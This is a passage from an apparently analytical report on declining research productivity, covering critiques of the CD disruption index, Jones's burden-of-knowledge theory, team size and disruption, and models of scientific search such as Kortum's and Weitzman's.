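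Take the example with an *F* of 10, a *B* of 5 and an *R* of 5. Suppose the author adds one reference to a well-known paper, which 480 other papers go on to cite over the next five years. *R* rises to 485, and the score drops from 0.25 to 5 ÷ 500, or 0.01, although the discovery is the same. Rearranging the formula shows why this happens:

CD index = [(*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B*)] ÷ [1 + *R* ÷ (*F* + *B*)]

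The first bracket lies between −1 and 1, but the second has no upper limit. As *R* grows relative to the work's own citations, the score approaches zero.

Park, Leahey and Funk tried to correct for longer reference lists by subtracting the number of references from *R*. In the example, if the paper has 30 references, this lowers *R* from 485 to 455 and raises the score only from 0.010 to 0.011. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) object in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the correction is far too small, because *R* depends on how many papers cite those references, not just on how many references there are.

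They tested their explanation by simulating two sets of growing citation networks. In both sets, reference lists lengthened steadily under the same rules for the first 107 periods. After that, the lists kept growing in one set, to 73 references, and stayed at 34 in the other. While the lists were growing, average scores fell by about as much as in the 2023 study. Once the lists stopped growing, scores began to rise. The simulated papers contain no ideas, so changes in citation alone can produce a decline of this size. The simulation can't show how much of the real decline they caused.

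Petersen and colleagues looked for evidence in real papers by comparing two article formats in the journal *PNAS*. Between 2011 and 2015, authors could publish either a standard article or a longer, online-only one. The longer articles averaged 57 references, against 41 for the standard ones, but were similar in citations received and number of authors. Their disruptiveness scores were slightly closer to zero, and the additional references accounted for the whole difference. Authors chose the format, so the articles may have differed in other ways, but the result is what citation inflation would produce.

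Petersen and colleagues also analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, controlling for references, citations and number of authors. The remaining trend was negligible, with a rise of 0.06 standard deviations after 2008. Bentley, Valverde and colleagues (2023), in *Is Disruption Decreasing, or Is It Accelerating?*, adjusted the index for the growth in papers and citations. According to Petersen and colleagues, they found that disruption rose from the early 1990s to 2013.

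In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues object that the period from 1995 to 2015 came after the steepest decline. This is fair, since a flat trend after 1995 doesn't explain a fall before 1990. They also object that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with more than 1,000 citations or fewer than ten references. The first exclusion can't have changed the average much, because together with a limit on team size it removed only 0.26 per cent of the papers. The second could have changed it more if disruptive papers tend to have short reference lists.

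When citation inflation increases *R*, positive and negative scores both move toward zero, but their signs don't change, because the sign depends only on whether *F* is larger than *B*. Growth in *R* therefore can't explain why, in a study of 41 million papers cited by Wu and colleagues, the share with positive scores fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020. However, longer reference lists can also increase *B*, since each additional reference is one more that later authors might cite as well. More self-citation would also increase *B*, as would online links that lead readers from a paper to its sources.

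The dispute then depends on why reference lists have grown, which none of these regressions can establish. If authors cite more because searching has become easier, researchers should remove the effect of longer lists before drawing conclusions about originality. But if authors cite more because their work depends on more earlier research, removing that effect also removes part of the change the index is supposed to detect.

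### Missing patent citations

A more specific fault in the patent data is that Park, Leahey and Funk did not count citations to anything from before 1976, when machine-readable US patent records begin. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, illustrate the effect with two patents. One from 1980 cites 13 patents granted between 1958 and 1974, but has no references in Park, Leahey and Funk's data. One from 2003 cites 11 patents granted between 1987 and 2001, and all 11 are in the data.

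In the study's data, 38 per cent of patents from 1980 had no references, but when Macher and colleagues restored the older citations, the share fell to less than 2 per cent. This also lowered the average disruptiveness score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09, and they calculate that the missing citations account for 88 per cent of the reported decline from 1980 to 2010. They also deleted citations to patents from before 1986, and then from before 1996. Each time, scores started high just after the cut-off and fell steeply, which is strong evidence that the cut-off causes most of the pattern.

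*Research has lost none of its innovative drive* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2024) reports that the average still fell after the correction, from 0.09 in 1980 to 0.04 in 2005. Lorenz-Meyer calls this fall slight, and it is small in absolute terms, but the average dropped by more than half. The fall is also much smaller than the 0.155 decline that Park and colleagues found with the dummy variable, probably because the dummy adjusts for patents that lost all their references but not for those that lost only some. Restoring the missing citations is therefore the better correction for patents.

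Because of a change in the law, the US patent office has published applications 18 months after filing since about 2000, and inventors often cite these instead of the patents that follow. Counting citations to applications lowers recent disruptiveness scores and makes the average roughly stable since 2005. Macher and colleagues also found that the number of patents with scores above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016, particularly in information technology. Total patenting also rose steeply, so the share of highly disruptive patents may still have fallen.

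### An inventory of 105 studies

Supporters of the original finding point to the number of other studies that agree with it. Wu and colleagues list 105 studies with evidence on trends in disruptiveness, and the large majority report a decline. They found these studies mainly by searching 1,587 works that cite at least one of four well-known papers on disruption, including the 2023 study. Park, Leahey and Funk, who wrote that study, are three of the inventory's five authors, and their reply to Holst and colleagues is one of the 105.

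The authorship doesn't make the list wrong, but readers should treat it as one side's case. The studies also aren't fully independent, because many use the same data. Twenty use a database called Microsoft Academic Graph, and seven others use SciSciNet, which derives from it. If missing references or longer reference lists distort scores in one of these studies, they probably distort them in many of the others.

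Missing references can't explain declines found without citation data. An analysis of wording found that the average disruptive potential of US patents had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, and other studies report that firms overtake their rivals less often than before. But Kelly and colleagues also compared the wording of US patents and found a wave of breakthroughs from 1985 onward, so the result depends on what researchers look for in the text. Firms might overtake each other less often because large companies have become harder to challenge, even if new ideas are as good as ever.

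The inventory also includes declines among 4,114 car models, 12,554 mobile products, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. These declines have little bearing on whether physics or biology is running out of big insights. The product studies may also have a version of the 1976 problem. In the mobile phone study, all four companies' most disruptive products belonged to their earliest product lines, and the earliest products in any dataset have few or no recorded predecessors.

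Wu and colleagues argue that the exceptions to the decline make a purely mechanical explanation unlikely. Scores rose in research on fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research, although another study found a decline among AI patents. An error that affected every field equally would not produce such differences. But a young field has few famous older papers to cite, which keeps *R* small, so citation inflation could also leave new fields with higher scores than old ones.

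### What the index measures

Even a perfectly measured decline would leave open what has declined. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that the score shows how far a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. On average, that one reference receives about 40 per cent of all the citations to works on the paper's list. They therefore replace *R* with an estimate based on the most-cited reference alone:

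CD index ≈ [(*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B*)] ÷ [1 + 2.5 × citations to the most-cited reference ÷ citations to the paper]

In their data, the median paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. The second bracket is then about 300, so the score must be close to zero whatever later authors think of the paper. Only about 1 per cent of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference. Watson and Crick's paper is one of the clearest cases of displacement, because its double helix replaced the triple helix that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had proposed a few months earlier.

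If Lin and colleagues are right, average scores could fall because famous papers have become harder to displace, even if new ideas are as original as before. That would fit Chu and Evans's finding, described earlier, that a new paper's chance of joining the most-cited works shrinks as its field grows. Lin and colleagues still accept that disruptiveness has declined, and they side with Park and colleagues in the argument over works without references.

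They defend the index with a survey in which 20 scholars gave 190 responses naming disruptive and consolidating papers in their fields. The papers named as disruptive averaged 0.21, a score in the top 1 per cent, while those named as consolidating averaged −0.011. The survey is small, but it suggests that the index can distinguish disruptive from consolidating work among important papers. It doesn't show that the index works for ordinary papers, which largely determine the yearly average but would not be named in such a survey.

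In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) focus on these ordinary papers. If only three later papers count toward a paper's score, and two cite it but none of its references while the third cites both, the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. That is more than twice the average for Nobel-winning papers, but nobody would call the paper a breakthrough. They conclude that the index measures changes in whom researchers cite, which can happen for many reasons.

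Larrègue and Gingras support this with data from a 2026 article in *Science* by Cui and colleagues on disruption and ageing scientists. Iraq and Nigeria have the largest shares of papers with positive disruption scores, at 57.5 and 56 per cent. China's share is 26.9 per cent, although its researchers have had careers of about the same length. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite local work instead of the international literature. The data don't establish this, but it is more plausible than Iraqi papers being twice as likely as Chinese ones to overturn established ideas.

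The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A high score for a paper with hundreds of citations reflects the choices of many researchers, and experts tend to agree that such papers changed their fields. If a paper has only three citations, its high score may reflect one author's decision about what to leave out of a reference list. An average across all papers weights both scores equally, so the index is more useful for comparing well-known papers than for judging whether science as a whole has become less original.

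### A falling average with as many breakthroughs

Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, of which 100 are breakthroughs that score 0.8 and the rest score zero. The average score is 0.008. Decades later, the field publishes 100,000 papers a year, including 300 breakthroughs with the same score. The average is now 0.0024, a fall of 70 per cent, even though the number of breakthroughs has tripled.

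Park, Leahey and Funk similarly reported in 2023 that the number of papers and patents with high disruptiveness scores stayed nearly constant over the decades, while the total number grew enormously and the fields that produced the high scores kept changing. They took this as a sign that science had not reached its end. In the study of 41 million papers that Wu and colleagues cite, the number of highly disruptive papers remained stable for six decades, even as the share of papers with positive scores fell by more than half.

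A steady number of disruptive papers would match the example at the start of the report, in which the rate of discovery stays flat while research productivity falls. But the faults that affect the average can also affect the count. The highest group in the 2023 study, with scores above 0.75, includes every work that scored 1 because the database had no references for it. This error affects the counts for lower scores less, though citation inflation could reduce those counts over time and hide an increase.

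Big insights don't always have high scores either. Kohn and Sham's paper scores below zero because later researchers kept citing the theorems behind it along with its method. If more of today's breakthroughs are like theirs, the number of disruptive papers could fall even if the number of big insights doesn't.

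## The burden of knowledge: later starts, narrower expertise and larger teams

Research productivity can fall even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever, because researchers have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the growth equation) calls this the burden of knowledge. A rival explanation, fishing out, is that research gets harder because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

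### From longer training to larger teams

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from a difference between knowledge and other kinds of wealth. Parents can leave their child a factory or a patent, but they can't leave the child an understanding of chemistry. The rest of the mechanism follows in four steps:

1. People start life knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited speed, while each generation of researchers pushes the frontier of its field further away.
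2. The next generation can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower part of the field.
3. Narrow specialists can't carry out many projects alone, so they form teams.
4. Each researcher then achieves less over a career, both because the career is shorter and because someone who knows less of the field has less to combine into new ideas.

The invention of the microprocessor shows the third step, the need for larger teams. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

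### Six facts about inventors

Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' birth dates, so he searched a website built from public records and found dates for 56,281 inventors. He used an inventor's age at first patent as a sign of when training ended. He measured specialisation by how often solo inventors switched between 414 technology classes from one patent to the next. He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

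He reported six facts, three about change over time and three about differences between shallow and deep areas of knowledge:

| | Change over time | Where the underlying knowledge is deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 | More inventors |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | Almost no difference |
| Chance that a solo inventor switches fields | Down about 6% per decade | Less switching |

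The growth of teams is the best supported of these results. Jones found it in all 36 of the broader technology categories, and among companies, governments and independent inventors. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields in 34 of the 36 categories, but the probability fell by only about 3 percentage points per decade, from above 50 per cent.

The evidence on age is weaker. Jones couldn't see patents from before 1975, so he couldn't tell whether an older person's first patent in the data was really their first. He therefore studied only the 6,541 people who first appeared in the data after 1985, aged between 25 and 35. He could also find birth dates only for inventors who had given a postal code, nearly all of whom had not yet assigned their patent to an employer. Independent inventors may train differently from those in corporate laboratories, though controlling for who owned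 the patent did not change the trend.

The differences between shallow and deep areas are consistent but small. Jones estimates that a patent one standard deviation deeper than average has about 0.15 more inventors, and that a solo inventor of such a patent is only 1 or 2 percentage points less likely to switch fields for the next one. Depth is measured by counting citations, which is a crude way to measure how much someone had to learn, so the real differences may be larger.

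### Why harder fields don't take longer to enter

Inventors' average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, from furniture to nuclear technology and X-rays. This doesn't fit the prediction that inventors in deeper fields start later because they have more to learn. Team size varied much more across categories, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

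Jones explains this by assuming that people choose their field as well as how much of it to learn. If drug research paid better than toy design for the same training, more people would enter it, duplicate one another's work and drive down what each could earn. Incomes therefore even out across fields. In his model, the best amount to spend on training is a fixed share of lifetime income, so people with equal incomes train equally. What varies is how much of the field they cover:

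breadth of expertise = knowledge acquired ÷ depth of the field

Suppose everyone learns 10 units of knowledge, and designing a toy requires 10 units while developing a drug requires 30. A toy designer can work alone, but a drug researcher knows only a third of what is required and needs two colleagues. Over time, rising incomes lead people to train for longer, but they still end up with narrower expertise than their predecessors if their field deepens faster than their training expands.

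The model fits all six facts, but it fits the surprising one partly because Jones chose equations that produce a fixed share. Other equations would let training vary between fields. Universities could also produce the same pattern by giving degrees of similar length in every subject. The sample may also mask real differences, because Jones took these averages from inventors aged 23 to 33, which pulls every field's average toward the middle of that range. He found much the same with other age ranges, but they have the same problem.

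His better argument combines two of the trends. Researchers trained for longer but came out with narrower expertise, when longer training should have made them broader if the frontier had stayed where it was. If training rises by 10 per cent while breadth falls by 10 per cent, depth must have risen by 22 per cent (1.1 ÷ 0.9). This holds only if people spend the extra years learning. If they spend those years waiting for a permanent job or working on a supervisor's projects, careers can start later without any change in the frontier. A growing profession can also support narrower specialties, as a large city can support more specialised shops. The two trends could therefore have separate causes, though the burden of knowledge explains both.

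### Great discoveries at later ages

The burden should also delay the most important discoveries. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) collected the ages at which 547 Nobel laureates and 286 inventors from almanacs of technology did their best-known work. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after he allowed for changes in the mix of fields and countries. Only 7 per cent of the sample had done this work by the age of 26.

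Part of the rise has nothing to do with research. If there are more 50-year-olds in the population, they will make more of the discoveries even if nobody's abilities change. Jones separated the two effects for American innovators with this formula:

chance that a discoverer is aged *a* = (share of people aged *a* × their potential) ÷ (the same product added up over all ages)

An ageing population shifts discoveries towards older people even if potential at each age stays the same. If 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds had equal potential and nobody else made discoveries, the 50-year-olds would make a third of the discoveries when there were half as many of them, and half when the numbers were equal. Jones used census data on age shares to account for this and estimate how potential at each age had changed. He attributed about three years of the eight-year rise to the ageing population and about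 five to changes in careers. The typical great innovator became active at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000, and productivity later in life did not increase to make up for the later start.

Jones tested whether training delays achievement by looking at laureates who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when a world war began. They finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Their great achievements also came two to three years later in the case of the Second World War, but the First World War had little effect on the timing of achievements. So people generally have to make up interrupted training. This doesn't establish that longer peacetime training is equally necessary, since a university can require years of study that contribute little to later discoveries.

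Jones calculated that later starts cut an innovator's lifetime potential by 30 per cent over the century. He also estimated that the typical research worker contributed only about 30 per cent as much to productivity growth at the end of the century as at the beginning. His conclusion that shorter careers explain nearly half of this decline overstates their share, because restoring the lost years would raise each researcher's contribution only from 30 to about 43 per cent of its original level (0.3 ÷ 0.7). Later starts reduce that contribution by a factor of 1.4, which is small beside the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy. If the burden of knowledge explains most of that fall, it must do so mainly by narrowing researchers' expertise.

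Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, examined 525 laureates in the three science prizes and found that the average age had risen in every field:

| Field | Average age, prizewinning work before 1905 | Average age, prizewinning work after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

The later averages are uncertain by several years because few people had won a prize for such recent work by 2008, when the data end. The lengthening wait for a Nobel Prize probably doesn't cause the rise in laureates' average age at discovery. The committee doesn't give prizes to the dead, so a longer wait excludes more people who made their discoveries late in life, which should lower the average.

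The link with formal education is weaker than the theory might suggest. Among these laureates, each additional year before the highest degree was associated with prizewinning work only 0.3 years later. Laureates' age at their highest degree rose by about four years over the century, which at that rate would delay discoveries by little more than a year. Researchers may learn much that their formal degrees don't reflect, especially if they now spend several more years as junior members of someone else's laboratory.

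### Teams take over

Research teams have grown outside patenting too. Jones notes that co-authorship has increased since the 1950s in virtually every field of science, engineering and social science. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Over the same period, the share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent in the social sciences and, even in mathematics, from 19 to 57 per cent. The arts and humanities were the only fields where people still wrote more than 90 per cent of their papers alone.

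In the 1950s, a solo author in science was more likely than a team to write one of the most-cited papers. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Teams can cite their own papers more often, but excluding those citations reduces their average citation advantage by only 5 to 10 per cent. However, several authors can also publicise a paper to more colleagues than one author can, so the citations don't prove that teams have better ideas.

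Jones's theory predicts this growth in team size, but so do several simpler explanations. Particle physicists need many people to build and run an accelerator. Funding agencies may prefer large projects. Cheap travel and email make it easier to work with someone on another continent, and laboratories may now list people as authors whom they would once have thanked in a footnote.

None of these explanations accounts for the growth of teams in every field. Mathematicians, economists and sociologists use little expensive equipment, yet their teams have grown nearly as fast as those in laboratory sciences. Authorship customs differ widely between fields that show the same trend. Teams have also grown in fields where the number of researchers has risen slowly, so a larger profession isn't the whole explanation. Cheaper communication is harder to dismiss because it affects every field and could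 have made collaboration more common even if researchers had not become more specialised.

If the burden of knowledge drives the growth of teams, individual researchers should become narrower as teams expand, which the rival explanations do not predict. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared both trends using 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of authors per paper rose by about 37 per cent and papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics. But the established researchers who wrote them did not become narrower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the breadth of their previous five years of work rose by 0.019, too little to distinguish from zero.

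This is a problem for Jones's argument, because it suggests that teams can grow quickly without expertise narrowing further. But Nee and colleagues measured breadth from researchers' full publication records, so some of that breadth may have belonged to co-authors, masking a narrowing in individual expertise. A statistician who joins large teams in cardiology, ecology and psychology will have publications on all three subjects without knowing much about any of them. Jones had studied only solo inventors for this reason. Twelve years is also a short time to observe a process that takes place over successive generations.

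Early use of generative AI offers another clue about what co-authors contribute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated how much of the text in 144,930 papers from the *PLoS* and *Nature* journal families showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Papers with more of these signs tended to have smaller, less experienced teams, though the link with team size was weaker in the *Nature* journals. They also cite reports that teams of non-native English speakers shrank after ChatGPT's release and that solo papers have begun to recover in several disciplines.

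These are only correlations, and the AI score may partly reflect an author's command of English. But if a writing tool can replace a co-author, the co-author was probably contributing labour more than rare expertise. Some of the earlier growth in team size may therefore have come from more work per paper, which has little to do with how much researchers must learn before they can make new discoveries.

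### When the burden gets lighter

New discoveries sometimes replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Medieval astronomers who followed Ptolemy had to master an elaborate system of circles upon circles to predict the planets' positions. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses, and later astronomers could do without most of the old system. Critics of Jones's theory argue that such replacements are common, and that researchers often need to learn less after a breakthrough than before it.

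Few theories are replaced as completely as the Ptolemaic system was. Physicists still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's because it remains accurate for most purposes. When a breakthrough does reduce the burden of knowledge, it may do so mostly for the next generation, since the people who make it usually have to know the old theory well enough to see where it fails.

Quantum mechanics shows that the burden of knowledge can ease quickly. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism. Two years later he produced the first complete version of quantum mechanics, for which he won the Nobel Prize. Jones and Weinberg found that his youth was not unusual for the time. The share of prizewinning physics done by people aged 30 or under rose to a peak of 31 per cent around 1923, and the share done by people aged 40 or under peaked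 at 78 per cent around 1934. By 2000, the share done by people aged 40 or under had fallen to 19 per cent. Chemistry and medicine had no similar surge in prizewinning work by young scientists.

Other signs of a lighter burden appeared in physics at about the same time. Future laureates finished their doctorates earlier, and the most-cited papers relied more on recent work. However, physics had also become more theoretical. Theorists were on average 4.4 years younger than experimenters when they made their prizewinning contributions, so part of the change in age came from the shift toward theory. Age at prizewinning work fell and then rose within both groups, which suggests that this shift was not the only cause.

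The episode supports Jones's mechanism, because discoverers became younger when there was less to learn. It also means the burden can fall. Jones names scientific revolutions that simplify a field and a fast enough increase in technological opportunities as ways to escape it. He concludes that such revolutions are rare, because ages rose over the century in every field. But new fields begin with almost nothing to learn, and the science prizes leave most of them out. Steve Wozniak is among Jones's great inventors for an early personal computer, which he built in his mid-twenties.

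Researchers can also use tools that depend on knowledge they don't have. A biologist, for example, can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Critics take this as a sign that specialisation helps innovation more than it hinders it. They are right that any one researcher has to learn far less than the total amount of human knowledge. But inventors already had many such tools in the period Jones studied, and those who worked alone still became less likely to change fields. Tools may have slowed the growth of the burden without stopping it.

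The critics argue that science has aged because its institutions have decayed. They say reviewers and funders favour people they already know, prefer safe projects and add more hurdles before a young researcher can work independently. This could explain later starts and narrower careers in universities, but it fits patents less well, because the same trends appear among inventors outside universities, including the self-employed. It also doesn't readily explain why the ages of physicists, chemists and medical researchers changed so differently in the 1920s. Institutions may still have added to the delay since then, but reforming them would reduce only the part they caused.

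### Do small teams make more disruptive discoveries?

Larger teams could have a drawback besides the time people spend coordinating. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported that small teams tend to disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. According to *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), they calculated the CD index for more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. If they are right, the burden of knowledge does extra damage by pushing researchers into larger teams, which are less likely to overturn old ideas.

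Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, who blame citation inflation for the falling index, disagreed. Teams grew over those decades while longer reference lists pushed scores toward zero, so large teams would have lower scores on average even if team size had no effect. When the three controlled for the number of references and citations, they found that each additional author slightly raised the score.

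Lin and his co-authors, one of whom also wrote the 2019 paper, traced the disagreement to how many years of citations the researchers counted. Petersen and his co-authors had counted five years. Lin and his colleagues reproduced the positive effect with that limit, but it turned negative when they counted ten years or more. They found the same reversal when they compared short and long citation periods for the same papers, all published in 2005. They attribute it to small teams' papers taking longer to gain recognition, as sleeping beauties do.

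Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested this and other differences between the two studies together. They took 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine, and estimated the effect of team size in 320 ways, covering every combination of the choices in dispute. For example, half of the models compared each author's papers only with other papers by the same author, in case unusually original people prefer small teams. The results, in standard deviations of the disruption score, were:

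| Method | Effect of each additional author |
|---|---|
| Following the 2019 study | −0.024 |
| Following Petersen and his co-authors | +0.006 |
| Average of all 320 models | −0.007 |
| Average of the 60 most defensible models | −0.009 |

Leibel and Bornmann chose the 60 by keeping only models that controlled for citations, compared authors with themselves and used a wait of at least ten years. Of these, 58 showed a statistically significant negative effect and none showed a significant positive one. This supports the direction of the 2019 finding, but not Lin and his co-authors' explanation for the dispute. On average across all 320 models, a longer wait moved the estimate slightly in the positive direction, while comparing authors with themselves moved it much further in the negative direction.

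The effect is also tiny. A team of seven would score about 5 per cent of a standard deviation below a team of two, while a typical author scores about 30 per cent of a standard deviation below one in the most disruptive tenth. If the average team grew from two people to four, the score would be expected to fall by about 2 per cent of a standard deviation. Even if the index measured disruptiveness perfectly, the growth of teams could hardly have caused a large decline. The sample includes only papers whose references were all in the database, about 2 per cent of the total, so the effect might be larger in other fields. For now, there is little reason to think that larger teams are a major obstacle to big insights.

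### A limit on learning

The burden of knowledge and fishing out have the same effect on economic growth. Both lower *φ*, which measures how existing technology affects further research in the growth equation. In a simple version of Jones's model, where the cost of training is proportional to the amount learned,

*φ* = *c* − *v*(*d* − 1)

- *c* is the direct effect of existing technology on research, including any fishing out.
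- *v* measures how much a researcher's output depends on breadth of expertise.
- *d* measures how fast fields deepen. If it is 3, a 1 per cent improvement in technology deepens them by about 3 per cent.

Suppose *c* is 0.5, *v* is 0.5 and *d* is 3. When technology doubles, fields become eight times as deep. Incomes also double, so people can afford to learn twice as much, but their expertise is still only a quarter as broad as their predecessors'. This narrowing halves their output. Better technology alone would have raised it by 41 per cent, so output per researcher falls by about 29 per cent overall, and *φ* is −0.5. Maintaining the same percentage growth takes 2.8 times as many researchers, compared with 1.4 times as many without the burden of knowledge.

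In this example, ideas would become easier to find for anyone who could keep the same breadth of expertise. An economist who saw only the number of researchers and the rate of growth would still measure a steep fall in research productivity, and couldn't tell it apart from a fall caused by fishing out. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues therefore don't show how much of the decline comes from fishing out and how much from the burden of knowledge. Nobody has measured *v* or *d* for the whole economy, and Jones concedes that the stock of knowledge researchers must master is hard to measure directly.

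Running out of good ideas and taking too long to reach them have different remedies. If researchers are taking too long, then clearer textbooks, earlier specialisation for gifted students or a theory that replaces ten others would all raise research productivity, but better schools can't replace ideas that have run out. Jones thinks there is probably a physiological limit to how fast people can learn. AI systems may not share that limit if they can copy what they have learned instead of teaching each generation from the beginning.

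## Depletion and the rival explanations

"Fishing out" comes closest to the everyday idea that big insights are running out. But the best-known economic model of it doesn't assume a fixed number of ideas, and other economists argue that each discovery adds to the stock. Some researchers who study science itself think that plenty of ideas remain and that scientists have become worse at searching for them.

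### Why records take longer to break

The economist Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) treats research as a search among possible techniques. Each new idea is a random draw from an unchanging distribution, and it counts as a breakthrough only if it beats every earlier one. The tenth draw has a one in ten chance of being a record, because all ten are equally likely to be the best (Kortum 1994, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*).

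Suppose a laboratory tests materials for a lamp filament in random order. The hundredth material has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far. The best of the first 200 materials is equally likely to be in either half, so after 100 tests there is a 50% chance that the next improvement will take more than 100 further tests. After 1,000 tests, there is a 50% chance that it will take more than 1,000 further tests.

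Every doubling of the total number of tests adds about 0.7 records on average. If the number of researchers doubles every 15 years, the total number of tests eventually does too, so records arrive at a constant rate while the number per researcher halves every 15 years. The invented table at the start of the report shows the same pattern. Kortum wanted to explain a similar pattern in the United States, where domestic inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, although far more people worked in research by 1985.

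The number of records doesn't measure how much each one improves on the last. The next table shows the typical best result under three distributions. One has a heavy tail (the earlier formula for the importance of discoveries, with an *α* of 2), one has a thin tail, which makes very good results much rarer, and one has a hard limit of 10.

| Tests so far | Average number of records | Best result, heavy tail | Best result, thin tail | Best result, hard limit |
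|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 12 | 5.0 | 9.93 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 38 | 7.3 | 9.993 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 120 | 9.6 | 9.9993 |

With the heavy tail, each record is on average the same percentage improvement, so a steady flow of records produces steady growth. Kortum showed that, in his model, only this kind of distribution does so. With the thin tail, each record adds about the same amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. With the hard limit, records keep coming, but the improvements soon become negligible. Counting records can't distinguish these three cases, so a lengthening wait between breakthroughs is not enough to show that little progress remains.

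The model also assumes that a discovery never opens up new possibilities. Kortum left out such effects to keep the model simple, not because he thought they were unimportant.

### Species, elements and asteroids

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, looked for increasing difficulty in three fields where discoveries are easy to count. He used size as a measure of ease, since large animals and asteroids are easier to find than small ones, and heavy elements tend to be rare and unstable. His estimates imply these rates of decline:

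| Discoveries | Measure of ease | Period | Time for the measure to halve | Variation explained by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, mostly asteroids | Average diameter | 1802–2008 | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species | Average weight | 1760–2003 | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements | 1 ÷ atomic weight | 1669–2006 | 93 years | 35% |

Discoveries didn't slow down as they became harder to make. Each decade, scientists still described about 250 mammal species and found about four elements, and the number of known minor planets grew roughly exponentially. Arbesman argues that the rate of discovery depends on effort as well as ease, and that effort, including better instruments, made up for the growing difficulty.

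Size is a rough guide to how hard something is to discover. Arbesman points out that most mammals are small, so the species still undiscovered may be small for that reason alone. The trend is convincing for asteroids but loose for mammals and elements.

Stocks of this kind can run out completely. Ivar Sandström found the last major human organ to be discovered, the parathyroid gland, in 1880. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) compares such searches to collecting a set of coupons from random packets. Unlike the search in Kortum's model, this one ends when the set is complete. With 100 equally common coupons, the first 50 take about 69 packets on average, and the last one alone takes 100.

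Big insights mostly don't behave like coupons. Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, distinguishes searches in which each case has to be observed separately, as with species and planets, from searches in which an underlying structure lets people predict cases they haven't tried. Newton's mechanics, for example, applies to any bridge. An astronomer who finds an asteroid leaves one fewer for others to find, but Mendeleev's periodic table gave chemists a guide to the elements they were still missing. Neither the periodic table nor natural selection would appear in Arbesman's data, because they are theories about the things he counted.

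The comparison is still partly right, because people can discover some things only once. Lagrange said this of the system of the world, and the structure of DNA is another example. Arbesman's results are probably a good guide to what happens when scientists fill in a known category, but not to how many new categories or theories remain.

### More combinations than anyone can test

If new ideas are combinations of old ones, discovery increases the stock. The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to breeding new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. With *n* ideas, the number of possible pairs is

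pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs are useful, testing them all adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 pairs that nobody has tested. Repeating the process produces about 1.6 million untested pairs in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests.

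Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, since there are soon more possible ideas than anyone could test. This is nearly the opposite of fishing out. But the example assumes that the share of useful pairs stays at 1 per cent. If useful pairs became rare quickly enough, progress could slow even as the total number of pairs grew rapidly.

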